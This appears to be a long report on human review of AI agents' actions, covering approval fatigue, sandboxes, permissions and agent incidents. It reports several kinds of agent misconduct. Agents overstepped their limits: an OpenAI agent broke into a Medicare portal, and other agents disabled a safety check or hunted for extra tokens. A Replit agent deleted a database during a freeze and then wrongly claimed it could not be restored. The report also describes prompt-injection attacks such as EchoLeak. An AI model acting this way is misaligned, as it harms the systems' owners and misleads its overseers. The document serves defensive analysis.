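Surveys cover more of security work, but their measurements are much weaker. ArmorCode, which sells software for managing security findings, polled 200 senior leaders, most of them at companies with at least 10,000 employees. According to Help Net Security's *Automation, AI agents or people?*, 40% picked the amount of AI-generated code awaiting human review when asked to choose one significant software-security challenge from a short list. The other 60% may have had the same problem but considered another one worse.

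A survey of 200 practitioners by ProjectDiscovery, another security vendor, asked more directly about keeping up. CIO Dive reports that 38% said they were keeping up well with the code AI had added to their reviews, and nearly 60% said the task was getting harder. Respondents were judging their own workload, and their answers were not based on records of arrivals or waiting times.

Aikido Security, which sells automated security testing, had Sapio Research survey 200 security leaders and 200 engineering leaders at companies that build for the cloud. The resulting report, *State of AI in Pentesting*, covers penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into a system to find its weaknesses. The average test took 2.6 weeks and cost about €25,000. While 76% of respondents released significant changes at least weekly, only 21% checked security on every release. Among teams that released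 several times a day, 84% often or always received findings that were already out of date, compared with 26% of teams that released monthly or less.

The report is careless in places. Its summary gives 51% as the share of respondents whose releases suffer from slow testing, but its main text gives 64% for what seems to be the same question. Its best-known figure, that 76% had to "stop, restrict, or roll back AI-driven behavior" within a year, covers anything from a cancelled project to one blocked feature. ITPro reported this as companies halting AI projects, but Aikido's question also covered smaller restrictions.

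A review queue can also grow because each review takes longer. When Aikido asked survey respondents for the biggest bottleneck in fixing flaws that outsiders report, only 14% chose the number of reports, while 19% chose finding out whether the flaw was real and 21% chose working out how serious it was. Both of these tasks add to the time per review. If each of the hypothetical firm's 1,000 daily escalated actions took ten minutes to understand instead of two, its three reviewers would clear 144 a day, and the firm would need 21 reviewers to keep up.

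## What repeated approval requests do to human reviewers

The calculations for the hypothetical firm counted every two-minute review as equally good, whether it was the reviewer's first of the day or her two-hundredth. In practice, a reviewer's attention declines as approval prompts accumulate, which security writers call approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes users of the company's coding agent who have clicked "approve" so often that they no longer look closely at what they are approving. Anthropic has unusually good data on this and also a commercial reason to publish it, because it offers software that replaces most of the prompts.

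### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the main experiment, in which a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, since only the text had changed.

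Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated reviewer, which it calls auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the remaining cells of this table follow by subtraction:

| | Software blocked it | Software allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
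| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers would have added little as a second check after the software, raising the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943. They refused about 15% of the commands that the software blocked but only 5% of those it missed. Perhaps the commands it missed also looked more innocent to people, though six refusals are too few to be sure.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the software's rate stayed flat. This drop of 12 percentage points is the evidence for fatigue. But testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session, so most of the failure needs another explanation.

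### How much of this applies to a security team

Anthropic published these results in an article arguing for auto mode as the default, a week before it began making that change on several of its plans. The vendor recorded the answers, which gives some protection against bias. But Anthropic doesn't list the commands, say how many testers were in each stage of a session, or report how many harmless commands the software would have blocked. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, pointed out that the software still let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

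The decline during a session is also less certain than it looks, because each tester saw one dangerous command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked quickly from the start, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it timed the swap at random.

The testers also had nothing of their own at stake, because they were working in an environment built for the study. A sensible person might approve a strange command there just to get on with the task. Anthropic's figures from real use are consistent with the experiment, however. Among sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and the harm was graded by a model.

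People did much better in two smaller experiments. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond the assigned task. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave volunteers 12 requests each, half of them malicious.

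| Experiment | Reviewers | Bad requests | Share of bad requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One per session | 13.6% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 people outside software | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |

Yan's participants read plain descriptions instead of commands, and the whole session took about 11 minutes. A "bad" request could be as mild as an unrequested phone call to the airport, which 30 of the 34 participants allowed. The three percentages therefore don't measure the same ability, but they do show that 13.6% is not a fixed limit on what people can catch.

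A security team should have some advantages over Anthropic's testers. Its members know what a dangerous command looks like, have to answer for the consequences, and review actions as their job, while for the testers reviewing was an interruption. But a developer usually knows what her agent is supposed to be doing, while a security reviewer may see a single action from an agent she has never heard of. The security reviewer's detection rate is probably well above 13.6%, but we can't tell from this study by how much, and a company shouldn't use the figure to plan its staffing. The decline over a long session seems more likely to apply to security teams, because it doesn't depend on the testers' lack of expertise.

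### What users do with the prompts they get

Outside the experiment, Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts; in March it reported 93%. A high approval rate is little evidence of careless review by itself, because if one request in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer still approves 99.9% of them.

The more telling comparison is with the plans Claude proposes before starting work, 39% of which users reject. They may well reject them because they prefer a different design, so the figure doesn't measure how well they notice danger. But it does show that users will read a request and object to it when they have an opinion about its subject.

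Many users also arrange to see fewer prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some kind of shell command run without approval. Anthropic gives figures of 5% for rules that allow every command and 43% for rules that allow anything run through a programming language such as Python. The second kind is nearly as permissive as the first, since a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the 43% refers to all users or only to those who wrote rules. At some point, 62% of users had either switched the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off.

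*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, found that how closely people watch an agent depends on time and tiredness, but also on how risky the task feels and how much they trust the agent.

Yan found no sign that people who see fewer prompts examine each one more carefully. One group in her experiment wrote standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They then received 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, but stopped only about 40% of the actions that went beyond the task, compared with 59.6% for people who decided on each action individually. Participants had explicitly approved most of the actions that got through. Yan added people to this group after the initial random assignment, and 18 prompts are hardly enough to tire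 anyone, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from reducing prompts when there are many more of them.

### When the damage is real

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, 205 of them from GitHub issues. The reports cover the two years to March 2026 and describe 158 confirmed incidents, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses that had not yet led to either. The researchers developed their categories by hand on 100 reports, had an agent label all 290, and checked its labels.

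Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80 of these, the software had approved actions automatically, typically because the user had turned on "YOLO mode" (for "you only live once"). In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information to judge by. At least six reports involved both problems.

In most of the 105 cases, there was no approval prompt, so users could not have clicked "allow" too quickly. Zhong and colleagues explain that users turn on automatic approval to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. That is plausible, but public reports can't show how many users did it for that reason and how many just wanted to work faster. They also can't show how often prompts prevent harm, since few people report denying a request when nothing went wrong.

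The 31 uninformative prompts would have been a problem even for a rested reviewer. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever the script contains. In another example, OpenAI's coding agent Codex asked its user to approve a long line of chained shell commands just to replace one word in a file. Reviewers also can't count on the agent to correct their mistakes afterwards. In 68% of the reports that showed how the agent reacted to the damage, it carried on as if nothing had happened.

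A better approval prompt can help. Hossain and colleagues describe a scenario that could have happened to the invoice agent. A user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but hidden instructions in a supplier's note make it copy the raw invoice rows into the report. The agent then asks to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The request looks fine because the recipient is approved and the file name is harmless.

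With the conventional prompt, participants refused 45% of malicious requests. When the screen also showed the exact details of the request, the user's original restriction and a full log of earlier steps, they refused 67.5%. Another version contained the same facts as the log but added a sentence on their combined effect, for example that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows. Refusals rose to 75.8%, although with 20 people per version this last increase could be due to chance. Participants also approved slightly fewer harmless requests, 85.8% compared with 91.7%.

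### Why people miss what they are asked to catch

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* describes five experiments on it, in which Chiara Marcoccia, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro asked 3,132 participants difficult questions. Participants could always say that they didn't know. When they also saw a deliberately wrong AI suggestion, their accuracy fell to about a third of its usual level and their confidence almost doubled. Rewards for correct answers and penalties for wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly. This weakens the objection that Anthropic's testers failed merely because they had nothing to lose, although answering quiz questions differs from guarding a company's database.

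Expertise may not protect people either. In another Anthropic experiment, reported in Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, 50 analysts with experience in causal inference used an agent to evaluate a fictional advice programme for farms. At each of four decisions, the researchers had told the agent to favour one of two reasonable methods, picked at random. The analysts chose the favoured method 86% of the time, compared with about 50% expected without any influence. These choices weren't mistakes, since either method was reasonable, and the agent had less influence on the analysts' final recommendation. But a reviewer who reads an agent's explanation of its own request faces the same kind of pressure.

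Loss of vigilance is a decline in detection during a long watch. The classic study is Norman Mackworth's clock test, published in 1948 and prompted by radar operators who missed submarines. For two hours, participants watched a pointer move around a blank dial in small steps and pressed a key whenever it jumped twice the usual distance. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half-hour. Unlike the clock test, an approval prompt requires an answer every time, so a reviewer can't simply overlook it, but she can answer without reading it.

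Experience can also make reviewers less careful, even when they are well rested. A Drexel University professor quoted by Inc. Russia says that when an AI system works reliably for months, its users learn that checking rarely changes the result.

People also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, a task modelled on baggage screening. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Searchers who seldom find anything give up on each image sooner. Reading a command is a different task from searching a picture, but a reviewer who has allowed 500 harmless commands has a similar reason to stop looking early. The rarity of bad requests may also help explain why people did worse in Anthropic's experiment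 than in the two smaller ones, where bad requests were common.

### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the problem goes beyond single sessions. They start from the "irony of automation", which Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more work a machine takes over, the less its operator practises that work, and the less prepared she is to step in when the machine fails. Agents also produce a huge amount of material to follow. Inc. Russia reports that Anthropic estimated even its non-technical employees would need half their working time to read everything their agents produce in a day.

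Mitchell and colleagues argue that a reviewer who mostly approves an agent's work gradually loses the skill and the habit of doubt that she needs to review it. They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers count approvals as success when they train a model, the model may learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries, which make it even easier for a tired reviewer to approve bad actions.

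This position paper draws on other people's research, and the evidence for lasting harm is thinner than the evidence for short-term fatigue. Some of the evidence for lasting harm comes from people who wrote essays with chatbots, and some from developers' accounts of their own experience. Anthropic's experiment showed a decline within sessions, not over months, so it doesn't fill the gap. The paper addresses the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. It argues that a search engine gives users a document to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorize an action in the middle of an unfolding plan.

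Their remedies include rotating reviewers between tasks, enforcing breaks, separating roles and adding deliberate friction. They don't test these together or estimate how much of reviewers' time the remedies would take, but the hypothetical firm from the previous section gives a rough idea. It escalates 1,000 actions a day. At two minutes each, reviewing them takes about 33 hours, which is a day's work for slightly more than four full-time reviewers.

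Rotation spreads the same 33 hours of review over more people. If nobody reviews for more than two hours a day, the firm has to train 17 people. A ten-minute break in every hour cuts a reviewer's capacity from 240 actions a day to 200, so the firm needs five reviewers, all working at full capacity. The benefit may be modest. If the reviewers behaved like Anthropic's testers, replacing tired people with fresh ones would raise detection of dangerous commands from 5% to only 17%.

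Role separation means a reviewer shouldn't benefit from the output she approves. A sales manager who wants a contract out today is a poor judge of whether the agent should send it. A reviewer from another department doesn't have that incentive, but she knows less about the customer, so each review is likely to take longer. The extra time seems worth it for actions that move money, and many finance departments already separate these roles.

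Friction means making the reviewer think before she can approve. She might have to record her own view before seeing the agent's, or say which assumption her approval rests on. The analysts' experiment gives some reason to doubt that recording a view first would help. According to Mediafax, 60% of those who had already stated a preference switched when the agent argued for the other method, compared with 6% when it agreed with them. People may be less likely to switch if they have formally written their view down, but that would need testing.

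The consequence display has better evidence behind it, and the time it adds has been measured. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, it raised the median decision time from 16.3 seconds to 33.2. If one request in a thousand is malicious, reviewers using the conventional prompt would spend about 4.5 hours on the thousand requests for a 45% chance of catching it, or about ten hours per catch. With the consequence display, they would spend 9.2 hours for a 75.8% chance, or about twelve hours per catch. The extra 4.7 hours add about 31 percentage points of detection, roughly two-thirds of the gain from the first 4.5 hours. Both estimates are optimistic because they assume that people detect one bad request in a thousand as reliably as they detect six in twelve.

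Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. A company would learn more about its own staff this way than it could from Anthropic's testers. They warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse the results in performance reviews. But it takes little time. If the firm planted ten harmless imitations of dangerous requests among its 1,000 requests each day, its reviewers would spend 20 extra minutes on them in total, and after 20 working days the firm would have 200 results.

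## What goes wrong when actions are not reviewed

Unlike the dangerous requests that a firm plants to test its reviewers, real ones can do harm if they get through. What would have stopped them depends largely on why the agent acted. Anthropic gives four possible reasons in its account of auto mode. The agent may take more initiative than the user would approve, make an honest mistake about what its action will affect, follow a prompt injection, or pursue a goal of its own. A company also has to consider people who steal an agent's credentials and use them directly, which Anthropic reasonably leaves off its list because the agent may then have done nothing wrong.

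### An agent that exceeds its instructions

Anthropic keeps an internal log of its agents' misbehaviour. In one incident, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token for GitHub, a code-hosting service, to an internal computing cluster. In another, an agent tried to run migrations, which change how a database is organized, on a live production database. Anthropic attributes both to an "overeager" model that was trying to help and went further than the user intended. It doesn't report what harm followed or how often such incidents happen.

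Other examples adapted from the log look like ordinary problem-solving by a developer in a hurry. One agent got a login error partway through a task and searched configuration files for other tokens that might work. Another prepared to post a script on a GitHub page outside the company to share it for debugging. After a software deployment failed its safety check, a third agent reran it with the check switched off.

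An OpenAI agent went much further in June 2026. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. The internal agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models, and its task was to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It had no account or password there, but it found a flaw in the public interface that let it run instructions on the server. It used this flaw to list files, read parts of the portal's program files and settings, and create a small test file.

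OpenAI, the company responsible, found no evidence in its own review that the agent had opened patient records, taken credentials or kept a way back in. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also said that the evidence so far showed no broader compromise of the network, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI says its models were trying to look up answers and took actions the company did not intend. This fits Anthropic's description of overeager behaviour, since the agent was apparently still working on its assigned question when it broke in.

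A deployment review at OpenAI could have limited an agent without safeguards to fewer sites. A check before each action might have ended the run at the first health agency, where the failed attempt was already a warning. OpenAI found the breach only weeks later, in a review after the run. Few incidents are publicly documented in such detail, although an agent under test at an AI developer is not a typical company workflow, and an invoice agent would normally run on a model with its safeguards in place.

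### An agent that misjudges what it is touching

Anthropic's log also includes an agent that misinterpreted an instruction and deleted remote branches, which are separate lines of work on a shared code server. In the published version, a user asked for a clean-up of old branches. The agent listed the remote ones, selected some by a pattern in their names and issued the command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on her own machine. Anthropic classes this as overeager too, so the two causes overlap.

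In one case, a user asked an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched the computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it might have belonged to someone else. An approval prompt written by the agent is weak protection because it would repeat the agent's mistake. A reviewer who reads "Delete your job?" needs to check the job's owner in the cluster's own records.

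The best-known deletion by an agent may also have involved a misjudgement. In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing Replit's agent, which builds software from plain-language descriptions, when it deleted his live database. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025) reports that the project was under a "code and action freeze" at the time and that the agent had explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval.

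Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent "in development" had deleted production data. The agent may have mistaken the live database for a practice copy, or it may have overridden the freeze. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent's answer was that it had panicked at empty query results, but a model's description of its own motives is poor evidence of what happened. Its answer that the database could not be rolled back was wrong, since Lemkin then recovered the data himself.

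The lasting harm was therefore small. The Stack, a technology news site, treated the incident as mostly a social media storm and criticized Lemkin for believing the agent about the rollback. Masad said Replit had backups that users could restore with one click. NDTV reports that he also promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem.

An enforced approval prompt could have prevented the deletion, since Lemkin would be unlikely to have approved it during a freeze. Reviewers could also have asked before deployment why an agent in development was able to change live data. The freeze was only an instruction to the model, whereas Masad's main remedy removes the agent's access to live data by automatically separating the development and production databases.

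### An agent steered by prompt injection

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can draw on a company's mail, chats and documents. In 2025 the security company Aim Security showed that an outsider could have used it to steal such data by sending an email. The attack, known as EchoLeak, did not require the user to click on anything, according to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) breaks the attack into capabilities that Copilot needed for normal work. Copilot retrieved text from the email, treated part of it as instructions, looked up other internal content and placed that content in an outgoing request that the attacker could observe.

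Aim Security demonstrated a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, but there is no known case of anyone using it against a customer. Microsoft said in its disclosure that nobody had exploited it, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, also listed exploitation as "none" in the flaw's public record, GCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025). It did so three days after the flaw became public, so the entry adds little to Microsoft's statement.

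Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Both assumed that an attack could cause a serious loss of confidential data. Microsoft's score is higher because the company also assumed that an attack could affect systems beyond the vulnerable one and alter some data.

The absence of known victims is only partly reassuring, because a customer could not easily have detected an attack. An attack using a related flaw in ChatGPT's research agent would have sent the stolen data out from OpenAI's servers, so a company that monitored its employees' browsers and laptops could have missed it. OpenAI fixed that flaw in August 2025, and there is no public evidence that it had victims either.

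Approval prompts would have done little to stop EchoLeak, because reading mail and searching documents are Copilot's normal functions. Microsoft could have found the flaw by testing before release. A customer reviewing the deployment could not reasonably have found it, but could have recognized the general danger. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Willison (2025) describes this danger as the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to hostile content and a way to send data out. A reviewer can look for these three features in any agent without knowing how an attacker would exploit them.

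### An agent whose credentials are stolen

Drift, Salesloft's AI chat agent for sales teams, had OAuth tokens for its customers' accounts at Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. In August 2025, an attacker used stolen copies of these tokens to export large volumes of data from many companies. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Google knew of more than 700 organizations potentially affected through this one integration.

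*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attacker searched the exported records for passwords and access keys to cloud services. If an employee had once pasted a password into a support case, the theft could therefore give the attacker access to a second system that Drift had never connected to. Larsen, Lin and their colleagues work for Google and its security firm Mandiant, which Salesloft hired for the investigation. They don't explain how the attacker obtained the tokens.

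An approval prompt inside Drift would not have stopped the attack, because the attacker sent queries to Salesforce without going through the chat agent. Before deployment, a customer could have asked how much of its Salesforce data the agent needed. After deployment, the best chance of catching the attack was in Salesforce's logs. The attacker deleted the query jobs but not the logs, which recorded requests that would look odd for a sales chat agent, such as counts of every account, user and support case.

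### An agent that pursues a goal of its own

In March 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had not seen this in practice, though it tests every model for it. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal evaluation. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI found that the agents behaved worst when given a task that might be impossible and a lot of time and computing power to spend on it. The agents also lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public products.

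When an agent breaks into a system to complete its task, this looks more like extreme overeagerness than an independent goal. The agent would have no reason to break in if it could complete the task legitimately, whereas an agent with its own goal might do so anyway. A reviewer who sees only the break-in can't distinguish between these cases, but the difference matters little for the immediate response. Anthropic advises blocking the action whatever the cause.

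OpenAI's finding may be useful for much smaller incidents. Anthropic's agent began to search for tokens after a login error, and another skipped a safety check after failing it. The Medicare agent had just failed to get data from a different agency. All three looked for a way around an obstacle. Agents run into errors all day and usually handle them harmlessly, so flagging every error would produce too many false alarms. But the few actions that follow a refused login or a failed check seem to deserve closer review than the average action.

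### How long discovery takes

| Case | Start | Discovery | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | July 2025 | Lemkin found the deletion himself; Fortune doesn't say how quickly | Masad responded publicly by 20 July |
| EchoLeak | No known attack | Aim Security reported the flaw in January 2025 | Microsoft fixed it in May |
| Salesloft Drift | 8 August 2025 | By 20 August, when Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens | Google confirmed on 28 August that the attacker had also used tokens for email accounts |
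| Medicare | 19 June 2026 | In August; OpenAI had recorded the breach by the 12th | OpenAI emailed the Australian agency on 10 September |

Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers, so customers didn't have to install anything. For about four months before the fix, Microsoft knew about this serious flaw while customers used the product unaware of it. The date of the fix comes from the security vendor Field Effect.

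In the Medicare case, OpenAI sent its email 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after it had recorded what happened. The email went to a public inbox for security tips, and almost 36 hours passed before anyone at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, began to deal with it. The agency confirmed the flaw on 15 September. Its own systems had not detected the break-in, and Albanese wanted the investigation to find out why.

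The victim of a breach therefore may not find out about it even when the agent's owner does. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the Australian parliament that they could choose whether to report breaches by their agents, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The government plans to make such reports mandatory. Fortune (2026) describes another delay, after a group of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters had reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured employees.

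Most companies won't have a parliamentary inquiry or a reporter to establish the dates. In Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), a survey paid for by the agent-security vendor Zenity, 58% of organizations said they took five hours or longer to detect and respond to an incident. This is much faster than the OpenAI and Drift cases, but famous cases are probably slower than average, and respondents can't time incidents they never discovered. The question combined detection with response, so the answers don't show how long incidents went undetected.

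### Why scale makes the harm worse

Suppose each of the hypothetical firm's 2,000 agents has a 1 in 2,000 chance of malfunctioning on any given day, independently of the others. On average, one agent malfunctions each day. That agent takes 50 consequential actions, which a reviewer can check in 100 minutes.

Suppose instead that the firm built all 2,000 agents from one template, with a flaw that appears on one day in 2,000. The long-run average is the same, but every agent malfunctions on the same day. If the agents work around the clock and the firm needs five hours to stop them, they will take nearly 21,000 actions in that time. At 720 reviews a day, the firm's three reviewers would need 29 working days to check them all, doing nothing else. The Drift theft had this pattern, since attackers used one set of stolen tokens to open hundreds of companies' records within days. A shared system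 is also easier to repair. Microsoft, for example, could protect every customer from EchoLeak with one fix.

Actions that are each acceptable can also harm a company in combination. Suppose the manufacturer from the invoice example adds two more agents. One updates suppliers' contact details from the signatures of incoming emails. The other changes a supplier's bank account when the listed contact confirms the new number. The invoice agent prepares payments to whatever account is on file. If the first agent accepts a false signature from an outsider, the outsider becomes the listed contact and can confirm a false bank account to the second agent. A clerk who checks the final payment sees the right supplier, the right amount and an account that matches the company's records.

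None of the three agents has exceeded its instructions, and each could well have passed a separate deployment review. A reviewer would find the weakness only by checking where each agent gets the information that the next one relies on. In this example, a phone call to the supplier's known number would expose the fraud.

Large numbers of actions also make it harder to find out afterwards what happened. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a retrospective review of "billions" of evaluation and training runs. Reviewing one billion runs by hand, at two minutes each, would take about 17,000 people a year, so software must have done most of the searching. Software may miss a kind of misbehaviour that nobody designed it to recognize. A search also requires logs that still exist. The companies affected by the Drift theft could look for the attacker's queries only because deleting the query jobs had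 left the logs intact.

### Failures that no reviewer would have fixed

With approval prompts in place, a reviewer who never tired and refused every dangerous request she saw would have saved Lemkin's database and stopped the deletion of the branches. She would not have prevented the Drift theft, because the attacker never sent a request through the agent. With EchoLeak, she would probably have seen no request to refuse. In the Medicare case, she could have stopped the agent if she worked at OpenAI. At Services Australia, she would have reviewed only the agency's own agents, and preventing a break-in by someone else's agent required the agency to repair the flaw in its portal.

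A company that treated all of these as review failures would hire reviewers where it should change what its agents can access. Help Net Security similarly notes that agents with too much access can do damage in ordinary operation, without any attacker. A good reviewer could have stopped the Replit deletion, but even there, review was needed only because the agent had access to live data.

Nancy Wang of 1Password argues in the same article that agents with narrow, short-lived credentials "simply cannot access what they were never granted". This is largely right for stolen tokens, since a thief gets only what the token allows, for as long as it is valid. But OpenAI's agent had no credentials for the Medicare portal and still opened non-public files. Narrow credentials limit an agent only where the systems it can reach enforce their own access rules correctly. A company can't count on every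 website to do that, but it can limit which websites the agent reaches.

Agents can make mistakes even when they have the right access. A developer's agent may need permission to delete branches, but no permission setting can establish whether she meant "old branches" to include her colleagues' work. Similarly, the invoice agent must be able to email suppliers, so its permissions allow it to ask about 40 missing boxes, but also to accept the supplier's figure and promise to pay for all 440.

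## Reducing what needs review: permissions, rules and isolation

A person should decide whether to pay for all 440 boxes, but most of the invoice agent's daily work is more routine, and a company can keep much of it out of the review queue. It can remove the agent's access so that an action becomes impossible, isolate the agent so that a mistake does little damage, or approve a whole class of actions in advance.

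### Access for one task at a time

Over a year the invoice agent needs every supplier's orders, but for any one invoice it needs only one supplier's. If the manufacturer's systems support permissions that narrow, it can issue a new credential for each run:

1. An invoice arrives, and an ordinary program matches the sender to a supplier.
2. The program requests a token that can read this email and this supplier's orders and deliveries, and can create one payment draft.
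3. The agent uses the token for its tool calls.
4. The token expires after 15 minutes.

The PDF might still contain a hidden instruction to send the supplier a competitor's prices, but the agent could not look them up, so nobody would have to check its emails for them. The token's short life also limits how long a thief could use it. The Drift attackers used stolen tokens for up to 12 days before anyone revoked them. A 15-minute token would have been useless for nearly all of that time, unless the attackers could also request new ones.

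Anthropic does something similar in Cowork, its desktop agent for office work. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that the user's credentials stay in the computer's password store, while the agent's environment gets a narrower token for the session. Anyone who needs to stop the agent can revoke that token without locking out the user. The web version of Claude Code keeps the real GitHub credential away from the agent. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), a separate program attaches the credential only after checking that the agent is sending its changes to the right branch.

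Agents that start other agents make this harder, since each new one needs its own limits. ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026) reports that Amazon Web Services has launched a service that gives every agent and sub-agent a verifiable identity with its own credentials. Someone still has to decide what each agent may do with those credentials.

### Sandboxes and the 84% figure

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files and servers a program can reach. In Claude Code's sandbox, the agent can change files only in the project folder and connect only to approved servers. If it tries to go beyond these limits, the user gets an approval prompt. The operating system applies the same limits to any script the agent starts, so even a script that the user approved without knowing its contents can't change files outside that folder or contact an unapproved server.

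Anthropic considers limits on both network and file access necessary. An agent with unrestricted network access could send out any secret it can read, and one with unrestricted file access could tamper with the system to escape the sandbox.

The sandbox cut permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's "internal usage", according to the October 2025 article, which doesn't give the number of developers, the period or the method. Anthropic repeated the figure in May 2026. It describes the company's own staff writing code, and nobody outside the company appears to have checked it. A large drop is expected because actions inside the boundary no longer trigger a prompt. The figure doesn't show whether fewer harmful actions got through.

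Even so, the reduction could help reviewers a great deal. A developer who used to see 50 prompts in a session would see eight, mostly about something unusual, such as a new server. Fewer prompts should also reduce the fatigue that Anthropic's testers seemed to show late in a session.

An accounts department can't expect the same reduction, because its invoice agent has to change the accounting system and write to suppliers, while a coding agent does most of its work in one folder. A sandbox would help the invoice agent open suspicious attachments safely, but the agent has to act outside the sandbox to make a payment.

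Isolation also creates problems for the security team. Cowork originally ran in a full virtual machine, a simulated computer inside the real one, and any failure during start-up made the product unusable. Anthropic later moved the agent's main loop outside the virtual machine and left only code execution inside. The virtual machine also prevented customers' security software from inspecting what the agent was doing. Anthropic now lets administrators export event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this doesn't replace live monitoring.

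### Allow, ask and deny

For actions that must reach other systems, a company can put a checkpoint between the agent and its tools. AWS sells one called AgentCore Gateway, and its rule system became generally available in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*. The gateway checks every tool call against the company's rules before it goes through. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains that the gateway blocks all calls by default. A "permit" rule allows specific calls, and a "forbid" rule overrides any permit.

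Claude Code has a third kind of rule, "ask", which sends the request to the user. According to Anthropic's documentation, the software checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules. The first matching rule applies, even if a later one is more specific.

Suppose the manufacturer now lets the invoice agent release small payments by itself, and writes these rules:

| Request | Decision |
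|---|---|
| Change a supplier's bank details | Deny |
| Release a payment above €5,000 | Ask a clerk |
| Release a payment of €5,000 or less | Allow |
| Read invoices, orders and warehouse records | Allow |
| Draft a payment | Allow |
| Email the address on the supplier's record | Allow |
| Anything that no rule mentions | Deny by default |

The last row has to be a default. If it were a deny rule covering every request, it would come first and block everything.

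The agent first asks to draft a €12,000 payment for the 400 boxes that arrived. An allow rule covers drafting and no deny or ask rule does, so the draft goes into the accounting system without interrupting anyone.

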